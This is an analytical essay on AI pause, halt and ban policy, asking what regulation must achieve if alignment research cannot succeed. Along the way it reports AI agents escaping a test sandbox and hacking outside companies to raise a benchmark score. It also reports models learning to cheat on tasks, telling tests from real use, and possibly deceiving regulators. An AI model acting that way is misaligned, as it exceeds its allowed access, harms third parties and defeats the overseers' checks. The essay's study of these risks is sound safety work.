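# Buying time for AI safety research: what regulation must achieve if the research cannot succeed

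## What a pause in AI development is meant to buy, and what "futile" means

A pause in AI development is a halt, usually temporary, in training the most capable AI systems. Campaigners and researchers have called for one since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies also began to talk of slowing down. They usually argue that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, and that researchers may need more time to find out than they will have if companies keep racing each other.

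This reason for a pause assumes that the research would succeed if it had enough time. If it would not, a pause of six months or five years would end with the danger unchanged, and a government that believed in the danger would have to consider a halt with no end date, or a ban. Whether the research is hopeless is disputed, but one can ask what would follow if it were without believing that it is.

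### The terms

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. A program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well against some target. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

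Frontier development means training systems at or beyond the highest capability yet reached. If capabilities rise far enough, the result would be superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many leading companies have said they intend to do so within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology.

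Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers, or humanity at large, intend, and alignment research studies how to do this. Much of the difficulty comes from training. A developer has to turn an intention into a target that a computer can score, and the target may represent the intention poorly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this failure goal misspecification. Even with a sound target, the model may learn a goal that fits its training data but leads to unintended behavior in new situations.

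An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 looks like misspecification. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident did little lasting harm. The fear is that the same failure in a far more capable system could lead to what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

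### The argument for buying time

"Safety progress takes time", writes Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). If developers do not have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, Carlsmith continues, they will fail, and humanity will not survive the failure. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, but writes in a personal capacity. Laid out in steps, the buying-time rationale runs as follows:

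1. Developers are on course to build AI systems that could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction.
2. Safety research is behind. At the present pace those systems will arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe.
3. Safety research makes progress with time, so a later arrival would be a safer one.
4. Policy can supply that time by slowing frontier development.
5. So policy should supply it.

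The conclusion also follows only if the danger that a delay removes outweighs the harm it does. Carlsmith grants that delay does some harm, since it postpones any benefits safe AI would bring.

Each premise can be challenged. On premise 1, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. Soares describes the experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. On premise 2, Bengio and colleagues judged current techniques for managing risk to be "improving but insufficient", though their contributors disagreed about how adequate existing safeguards will prove. Competition is a problem for premise 4, because a company or country that slows down alone falls behind.

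Technical futility is the claim that alignment research cannot succeed, either ever or in any time that policy could provide. It denies premise 3, which sounds too obvious to need a defence, and leaves the other premises largely unaffected. Someone who accepts technical futility can still believe that dangerous AI is coming and that governments could hold it back, and if anything has more reason to want them to. But they have to give up the idea that holding it back for a while is enough.

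Some people want to buy time for purposes other than alignment research. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that companies, governments and society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks as they appear, improve security and oversee developers more closely. Axios reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke that month of giving society enough time to "harden" around new capabilities. Better computer security and better regulators would be worth having even if alignment research failed. But Soares doubts that they would help much against a superintelligence, and in particular that human security measures could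 contain a machine able to improve itself.

### The letter of March 2023

The best-known attempt to buy time is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. All other AI research could continue.

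The signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. Nine days later, the letter's organisers conceded in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but said a pause could help to channel the political will for it. They also explained that a pause could draw the line at GPT-4 by applying to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which they said most researchers regard as a good proxy for a system's power.

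The letter's signatories asked for a pause of at least six months, and they also held that powerful AI should go ahead only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. They did not say what should happen if six months passed without that confidence. This can be left open if we assume that safety research makes steady progress, since another six months or a few years will presumably be enough. Without that assumption, a fixed period may not produce the required confidence, and taking the requirement seriously means a halt of unknown length.

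More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. No pause followed, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted. In the same week, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work on advanced AI as still moving ahead fast, but credited the organisers with shifting public debate. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the Institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

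Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter, qualified this in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* (2023), observing that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the letter would have paused. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But one company's account of its own schedule falls far short of a verifiable pause by all AI companies.

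Even people who feared AI doubted that a six-month pause would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, objected at once that the moratorium should be worldwide and indefinite. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), when a group of researchers and campaigners debated pauses later that year, the organisers found nobody to argue for the letter's version. He reported that most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Alexander also noted that alignment researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on, so a pause just before dangerous AI arrives should help them more than an early one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later dismissed the 2023 proposal on similar grounds while calling for a slowdown in 2026. So the value of a month of research may depend a good deal on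 when the month comes, and an early pause can achieve little even if the research itself is not futile.

### Four senses of "futile"

A pause in AI development achieves its purpose only if safety researchers' goal is possible, they can reach it with the methods they have, they reach it before the pause ends, and they can tell that they have reached it. Each of these conditions can fail separately, and people who call alignment research futile do not always say which failure they mean.

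1. Alignment may be impossible in principle. Example: no amount of engineering time will produce a perpetual motion machine.
2. Alignment may be possible but need longer than any pause would last. Example: the work takes fifty years and the treaty collapses after ten.
3. Alignment may be possible but not with present methods. Example: alchemists could not make gold in a furnace, though physicists later made it by nuclear reactions.
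4. Alignment may be possible but never checkable before it is too late. Example: a system passes every test, and its makers learn whether it is safe only once it is too powerful to stop.

Each sense implies a different policy.

If alignment is impossible in principle, the policy is a permanent ban on AI that nobody can align, because no discovery could justify lifting it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes close to this position in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues from evidence in several fields that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. In an exchange that appears in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, answered a similar demand for perfect solutions by saying that the real world offers only "good enough" and "not good enough".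 Showing that perfect control is impossible would not be enough to justify a permanent ban, because good-enough control might still be possible.

If the only problem is that the research is slow, it is futile when it would take longer than a halt would last. A halt designed to last decades might make the research worthwhile again, and so might anything that speeds it up. Carlsmith worries that human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that they would need a very long time to solve harder versions of the problem, and doubts that an international halt could hold for decades. He hopes that AI systems will do much of the research, so that more of it could be done in a few years. On this reading, policy should aim for a durable halt, and a short pause is worth having mainly if it can be extended into one.

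A failure of methods also calls for a halt, but to give time for something other than more of the same research. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, believe that people at present levels of intelligence cannot solve the problem, as Carlsmith reports their view. They think humanity should first raise human intelligence and then let the enhanced researchers work on it. Carlsmith expects the biological routes to take more than a decade. A government that accepted this diagnosis would have little reason to devote those years to today's alignment programmes, and would end the halt when the new approach was available.

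The problem of checking is in some ways the most awkward, because the research might succeed without anyone being justified in saying so. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July 2026 statement as Xerxes wrote, in a comment that Zvi reproduces, that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". This worry has some support, since Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. Xerxes's "yet" suggests that such a test may still be found. The research is futile in this sense only if no such test will ever exist and no theory of how these systems work could take its place.

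If that is right, a licensing system that approves each new model after testing is no protection. Alexander points out that regulators could be worse than a total stop if AI systems can deceive them into granting approval. The policy would then have to be a halt whose end does not depend on test results, and it is hard to say what else it could depend on.

All four claims also depend on which AI systems they are about. Someone can consistently believe that nobody will ever align a superintelligence and that today's models, or somewhat better ones, are manageable. In that case, futility is a reason to stop development at some level of capability, but it doesn't determine which level.

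### Slowdown, halt and ban

The policies differ mainly in whether and when they are meant to end. A limited slowdown reduces the pace of development, or pauses it, and its supporters intend it to end after a stated or expected period. The 2023 letter is an example if read as a request for a six-month pause. An indefinite halt stops frontier development with no end date, though governments could lift it if set conditions were met. A permanent ban is intended never to be lifted.

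An "indefinite" pause can still end, though people often hear the word as "for ever". The Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. When it appeared in October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the proposal as a ban until the technology is safe to deploy. The proposal is narrower than a halt to all frontier development, because a company could keep training stronger models as long as it stopped short of superintelligence, but a wider halt could also be written to last until set conditions are met.

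In practice, these policies can be hard to tell apart. If alignment is impossible, an honest scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe will never form, and a prohibition that follows the Statement's terms would last forever even though nobody had decided that it should. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate whom Alexander summarises, pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. A permanent ban, meanwhile, lasts only as long as governments keep it, and any of them may later change its mind.

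## Why extra time loses its purpose if the research cannot succeed

A pause helps alignment research only if a solution is more likely at the end of the pause than at the start. A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows some less obvious consequences of this condition.

### A model of a pause

Suppose governments pause frontier development for T years, and somebody builds superintelligence soon after the pause ends.

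- S(T) is the chance that alignment research has succeeded by then. S(0) is the chance that it has succeeded if there is no pause.
- r is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence without a solution.
- r0 is the chance of catastrophe if they do have a solution. It is above zero because developers might apply the solution carelessly, and because people can misuse a machine that does what they ask.

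After the pause, the overall chance of catastrophe is

S(T) × r0 + [1 − S(T)] × r,

which is the same as r − S(T) × (r − r0). Without a pause it is r − S(0) × (r − r0). Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from pausing:

[S(T) − S(0)] × (r − r0)

Suppose the pause raises S, the chance of success, from 0.1 to 0.4, and that r is 0.9 and r0 is 0.1. The chance of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points, from 82% to 58%. If the research is futile, S stays at zero and the chance of catastrophe is 90% with or without the pause.

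This holds even if superintelligence is more dangerous. If r is 0.99, the pause gains almost 27 points when the research works and nothing when it doesn't.

Each of the four senses of "futile" gives S a different shape. If alignment is impossible, S is zero however long the pause lasts. If the work is merely slow, S stays near zero for decades and then climbs. If researchers are using the wrong methods, S stays flat until they change them. If nobody can check a solution, S may rise without anyone knowing.

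The model assumes that r is the same after the pause as before, but it might not be. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. In that case r goes up, and a pause during futile research does harm.

The model also assumes that nothing goes wrong during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead models a lab that can pause to do safety research while existing AI poses some danger each month, which the research gradually reduces. If the research has no effect, the monthly danger stays the same, so a pause adds risk in proportion to its length and brings no benefit.

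### More money for futile research

Someone can call alignment research futile and still ask for more of it. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* does both. It was posted on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its author no longer endorses it, but it clearly shows how the meaning of "futile" can shift.

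The author accepts a gloomy assessment by Yudkowsky for the sake of argument. In this view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, is coming soon, and alignment research is nowhere near a solution and probably won't have one by then. He therefore expects the first AGI to be misaligned and catastrophe to follow.

The author then proposes speeding up the research and slowing down AGI. The estimate for speeding up the research is guesswork. If the world spends $100 million a year on it, and progress grows with the square root of spending, then spending $2 billion a year would multiply the pace by about 4.5, and researchers could do 22 years' work in five. The proposals for slowing down AGI range from persuading OpenAI and tightening American export controls to military action against violators.

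In the model above, multiplying the pace by 4.5 replaces S(T) with S(4.5T). If alignment is possible and needs 22 years of work at today's pace, the money could make a five-year pause long enough. If alignment is impossible, S is zero at both T and 4.5T, and the $2 billion is wasted. If present methods cannot work, the money helps only if it goes to people with other methods. The advice therefore makes sense only if "futile" means "not in time". This seems to be the intended meaning, since the post denies that the problem is unsolvable.

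Some readers took "futile" in a stronger sense. One commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?* supposed that any AI would destroy the world, and wanted governments to dismantle supercomputers, shut the major chip factories and confiscate games consoles. The commenter then concluded that no government would agree to this, and that if alignment was impossible "we might just be doomed". The commenter did not call for research money, which is consistent with supposing that the research cannot succeed.

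### When nobody is sure

Almost no one has good grounds to be certain that the research cannot succeed. Suppose someone thinks the probability that it cannot succeed is p. If the pause gains 24 points when the research can succeed and nothing when it can't, the expected gain is (1 − p) × 24 points. This is 4.8 points at p = 80% and 1.2 points at p = 95%.

So someone who thinks the research is probably hopeless still has a reason to want a pause, though it is only a fifth as strong as an optimist's. Even so, if the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 4.8 percentage points would save almost 400 million people on average.

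But a smaller gain is easier to outweigh. In the example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the danger from existing AI starts at 0.235% a month. An optimist who is sure the research can work expects the pause to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 18% to 42%. If the monthly danger never falls, it would cancel that gain after about 30 years of waiting. Someone who is 80% sure the research cannot work expects a rise from 11.6% to 16.4%, which the same danger would cancel after about 12 years. Quick results therefore matter much more to the doubter.

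In the paper's example, which assumes that research is very productive at the start, an early month of pausing removes about fifty times as much risk as it adds. If those figures are right, even a small chance that the research works would be enough to justify pausing for the first few months. But someone who doubts the research has little reason to accept the figures.

### Using a pause to find out

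A government could also use a pause to learn whether the research is futile. Even if it expects the research to fail, it therefore has a reason to pause for a set number of years, look at the results and then decide what to do next.

How much would it learn? Suppose a government begins 80% sure of futility, and that if alignment is feasible, researchers have a 40% chance of recognisably solving it within ten years. If they succeed, the question is closed. If they fail, Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, gives

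0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.87.

Ten years of failure thus raises the government's confidence that the research is futile from 80% to 87%. The increase is small because feasible research would often have failed in that time too. Partial results might be more informative. For instance, researchers could try to predict how a new model will behave in situations unlike its training, and repeated failures on easy cases would be stronger evidence of futility than the lack of a complete solution.

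A proof that alignment is impossible would be quicker, if one exists. One commenter on the LessWrong post reports that Yampolskiy said such a proof would be highly valuable. The post's author wanted evidence that outsiders could check easily, since most ways of delaying AI have serious drawbacks and a false alarm would do harm. A government can hardly ask the whole world to give up a technology because a few researchers are pessimistic.

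Bostrom models something similar for individual AI systems. A developer has a system whose chance of causing catastrophe is unknown but between 1% and 99%. The developer tests it from time to time as safety work progresses, and a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which does better than a fixed date chosen without tests.

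The same holds for a pause meant to test the research. Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them, and this applies to such a pause too. If the pause must end after ten years whatever happens, learning that alignment is impossible does not lower the risk, because development resumes with r still at 0.9. The government needs to be able to turn the pause into a halt, and it probably has to arrange this before the pause starts. Bostrom lists among the dangers of an early pause that people may decide it was pointless and refuse another, and they could easily see ten years without a result that way.

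### What delay is worth without a solution

Even if the research is certain to fail, a delay may be worth having. People would go on living in the meantime, governments could deal with other problems that AI causes, and an unforeseen development might help.

If superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, the extra years of life are simple to value, because a ten-year delay gives ten more years to everyone who would not die of something else in that time. But if it might go well by luck, delay also postpones its benefits, and some people will die before they can receive them.

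Bostrom's simplest timing model weighs these against each other, counting only the life expectancy of people now alive. It gives them 40 more years each on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if its arrival goes well, since it might cure ageing. Let p now be the chance that it kills everyone. If safety research makes no progress, p never changes, and Bostrom's formula for life expectancy with a launch after t years simplifies to

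40 + e^(−t/40) × [(1 − p) × 1,400 − 40].

The term e^(−t/40) is the share of today's people still alive after t years. The bracket is what a launch gives each of them, minus the 40 years they would have had anyway, and it changes sign at p = 97.1%. Waiting reduces the share alive but doesn't change the bracket. Each year of waiting therefore shrinks the total gain from launching if the bracket is positive, or the total loss if it is negative, so it is best to launch now in the first case and never in the second.

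At p = 99%, for example, people can expect 14 more years of life if superintelligence comes today, almost 20 if it comes in ten years, and 40 if it never comes. A ten-year pause is therefore better than none, but anyone who wants it for this reason should want another ten years when it ends.

Bostrom's results for zero safety progress are always "now" or "never", rather than a finite wait, even when the assumptions change.

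| How Bostrom values future years | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | Now | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| As above, and life after superintelligence is twice as good | Now | Now | Never | Never | Never |

Even very slow progress changes the answer completely. If research cuts the risk by a tenth of one percent a year, and later years count for less, the best wait is 142 years at a starting risk of 50% and 825 years at 99%. So in this model, almost hopeless research justifies a very long wait that eventually ends, unlike research that cannot succeed.

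An older model, from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), has the same feature. It weighs the danger of superintelligence against other dangers that build up while humanity waits for it. As Bostrom summarises the result, the right time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement no longer exceeds the rate of risk from those other dangers. If safety is not improving at all, this condition is already met, and the right time to launch is now.

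Building superintelligence now is an alarming recommendation when the risk of extinction is 95%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the comments on the paper at LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than their own years of life, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, and did not claim that it was the right view or the one he would endorse all things considered.

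The "now" answers depend on survivors gaining 1,400 years of life, which Bostrom's model assumes whenever catastrophe is avoided. But if alignment is impossible, a superintelligence might spare humanity and still have no interest in curing its diseases. If survivors gained only 20 years, Bostrom's threshold would drop from 97% to 33%, and the answer at the 90% risk used earlier would be "never". McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, observes that delaying superintelligence could prolong other dangers it might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics, but that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the rest. If alignment is impossible, the danger from AI is very large, and any help it gave against pandemics would be a matter of luck.

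Extra time can still help with other problems that AI causes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a halt would also help with misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states. It adds that people who do not worry about misalignment might support a halt for these reasons. For these problems, a finite pause can be enough. A country might need five years to reform its unemployment insurance or to make laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, after which it can cope with somewhat more capable AI than before.

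But this justifies ending the pause only if development then stops short of superintelligence. Better unemployment insurance would help little if a 90% chance of catastrophe followed. Someone who believes the research cannot succeed and cares about these problems should want a temporary pause for AI that is merely disruptive and an indefinite halt for AI that nobody could control.

Finally, there may be a solution that nobody has thought of. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that unsolved problems always look impossible, and that nobody can put a sensible probability on an invention in advance. The commenter said that ten years earlier they would have given SpaceX's Starship rocket about a 2% chance of existing. The post's author agreed in general but disliked the example, because everyone already knew that such a rocket could work in theory. That seems a fair reply, since part of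 the disagreement is whether an aligned superintelligence can exist even in theory.

Anyone who hopes for a way out believes that S is flat for the foreseeable kind of research but might jump for some other reason, so they do not believe the research is futile in every sense. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a jump each year. The chance that it has happened is about 10% after ten years, 50% after 69 years and 63% after a hundred. This is a good reason for a long halt, but there is no right year to give up, because if the jump has not happened by year ten, the case for waiting is as strong as it was at the start. A permanent ban would also be wrong, because it would stay in force after the jump had happened.

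### How long a halt would have to last

A pause can safely end once the research has succeeded. If researchers finish in the tenth year, a collapse of the pause in the twelfth does no harm. But if the research cannot succeed, a halt protects people only while it lasts, and the original danger returns when it fails.

How long it lasts depends on the breakdown risk, the chance per year that the halt collapses or stops working. Call this h. If h is the same every year, the halt survives n years with probability

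(1 − h)^n.

Even a small yearly risk adds up. At 1% a year, a halt has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. The formula can also be turned round, to find the highest yearly risk that a given goal allows:

| Goal | Highest yearly risk for a 90% chance | Highest yearly risk for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 50 years | 0.21% | 1.4% |
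| 100 years | 0.11% | 0.69% |

A century is an arbitrary goal, but it would cover the lifetimes of nearly everyone now alive. For a halt to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, its risk of breaking down must be about 0.1% each year. For a 50% chance, the yearly risk must be about 0.7%. Published estimates of the yearly risk for agreements of this kind are far higher than either figure. An ordinary ten-year pause would have a 90% chance of lasting with a yearly risk of about 1%.

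The risk h covers every way in which a halt can fail. A major power might leave, a secret project might succeed, or better algorithms might make it possible to build forbidden systems on unregulated machines. If each of these had a one in a thousand chance of happening per year, the total risk would be about 0.3% per year, and the halt would have about a 74% chance of lasting a century. A negotiator who wants a 90% chance therefore has to keep all three risks combined within about one in a thousand per year.

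The value of h is also unlikely to stay the same for a century. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and doubles every twenty years, as it might if dangerous AI became steadily easier to build. The chance of lasting the century drops from 90% to about 41%. Policymakers would have to keep tightening the rules just to hold the risk steady.

A ban has a real chance of lasting forever only if h, the yearly risk that it breaks down, keeps shrinking fast enough. If h stays at any fixed level above zero, the ban will almost certainly break down eventually. A ban that began with a 1% yearly risk, and whose risk halved every twenty years, would have almost a 75% chance of never breaking down. The risk could keep falling like this if states came to regard building superintelligence as unthinkable and taught their successors to do the same.

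A halt that is waiting for a way out can manage with less. It needs the way out to come before the breakdown. If the way out has a chance u of appearing each year, the probability that it comes first is roughly

u ÷ (u + h).

With u at 1%, a breakdown risk h of 0.1% gives about a 91% chance of success, 0.7% gives 59%, and 5% gives 17%. In these cases, halving h raises the chance of success about as much as doubling u. If today's alignment research is futile but some alternative might still work, diplomats and inspectors may now be able to contribute more than the researchers.

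## The case for a limited slowdown: the research can succeed if it gets time

Supporters of a limited slowdown believe a few more years of alignment research would considerably raise the chance of a solution. Two detailed versions of this case appeared in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes for a year or two, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants about ten.

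### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judges any pause by what researchers would do with the extra time. He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things and sometimes do them unprompted, so researchers can observe real failures, look for the causes and test remedies.

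Two developments persuaded Amodei that researchers need more time to work on alignment. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI systems have done much more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked outside companies. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months, a similar group of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet. He believes that if a slowdown gained "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, and researchers used it for alignment, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

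According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants companies to spend the time on fixing weaknesses in their own operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and better tests. Some of this work is quite ordinary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026. Companies train models on large collections of programming tasks, some of which are impossible to solve honestly. A model can earn its reward on these only by cheating, so it learns to cheat. Engineers can find and remove such tasks, but companies that are racing each other put more urgent work first.

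Examples like this are good evidence against the broadest claim that safety research is futile, since more time would clearly make some models better behaved. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because methods that work well on today's models might fail on it. Amodei does not say how much the risk would fall, or how he arrived at his estimate of a year or two.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each leading company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding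 with authoritarian ones, limited to what they can verify. Model training would continue during all three steps.

### The 60 to 90 day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for the leading American AI companies. It would require them to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law's other two elements directly concern the pace of development.

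One proposal is a waiting period. A company with a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next before people have understood the last one.

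In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, but they suggest that the wait would have to be several times longer to gain the year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

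The other element is a rule that regulators should block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, but proposes no thresholds. If alignment research never succeeded and regulators could see that it had not, the rule would become an indefinite halt at the first threshold that mattered, at least in countries that adopted it. Lifland supports giving government the power to block models, but expects the decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature.

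Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first and partly because he believes that people can build it safely. He says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. The second omission is more serious here, because a promise to stop on learning that alignment is impossible is worth little without some idea of what evidence would count.

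Lifland also does not think that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to speed up their work. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, doing so probably requires an international deal.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project described such a deal in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, people delay it from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict it.

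Under the plan Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would first bring the world's AI chips under joint control. Only a few companies can make these chips, so both governments could send inspectors to the factories and trace nearly all existing chips. They would move the chips to licensed data centres where each side could see what the other was doing. Companies would keep developing AI there under a limit on its capabilities, which the two countries would raise together.

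About five years into the deal, AI would reach the level of the best human experts, and the governments would hold it there. Closely supervised AI systems would then do much of the alignment research. Once confidence in alignment was very high, the governments would allow development to continue to superintelligence, which in the scenario happens after roughly another five years.

The plan also requires companies to publish their research methods, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices and safety researchers can learn from each other. It aims to make the growth in computing power reversible, to avoid the explosive restart that Bostrom fears after a pause. New data centres would either have switches that let the rival power disable them or be built in third countries, where someone could destroy them without starting a war.

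Kokotajlo thinks all this needs years, for several reasons. A misaligned model may hide its faults, so developers cannot rely on quick trial and error. They may have to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence, and the delays add up. Safer designs may also be less efficient. For example, current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and a design that reasoned in an unreadable form might need only a fifth of the computing power. Developers in a race would be tempted to switch to that design, but with ten years they could keep the readable one.

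Kokotajlo expects progress in two stages. In the first, researchers would produce expert-level models that are honest as far as anyone can tell, and would understand fairly well how training made them honest. These models might still behave badly in situations nobody had tested. In the second stage, researchers would look for a more robust solution, perhaps a new kind of system whose good behaviour they can prove. Kokotajlo thinks such a solution probably exists, but allows that it may not. He reports that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect failure at the first stage, when decision-makers approve a model that only seems aligned.

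### Plan A or a full shutdown

The scenario compares Plan A with several alternatives, including "Plan S", which shuts frontier development down. Its preferred version of Plan S would stop development for at least three to five years and then resume it at a much slower pace than Plan A. This version is an indefinite halt, but its supporters still expect superintelligence one day.

Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he expects any deal to be fragile. He puts the chance that it dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35–40%. He therefore wants each year to produce as much useful research as possible, and he thinks researchers learn more from stronger models, as long as they can be confident that building them is safe. If the deal collapsed after three years, researchers would know more under Plan A than under Plan S, because they would have spent that time studying systems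 increasingly like the dangerous ones instead of weaker models.

Kokotajlo adds that better AI would bring large economic benefits, and that open projects that keep moving can stay ahead of a secret one. Lifland grants, though, that Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that it might be the better plan if the risk of collapse were very low. Kokotajlo says he might switch if Plan S proved more feasible and more stable. In reply to one critic, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

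Supporters of Plan S reply that Lifland underrates simplicity. Everyone can understand a rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour. Under Plan A, governments would have to judge repeatedly whether the next model is safe enough, and nobody yet knows how to write regulations that reliably distinguish good safety arguments from bad ones. Companies would also keep their momentum, with more powerful chips always available. One supporter cites human cloning, and more loosely nuclear power, as technologies that societies have held back.

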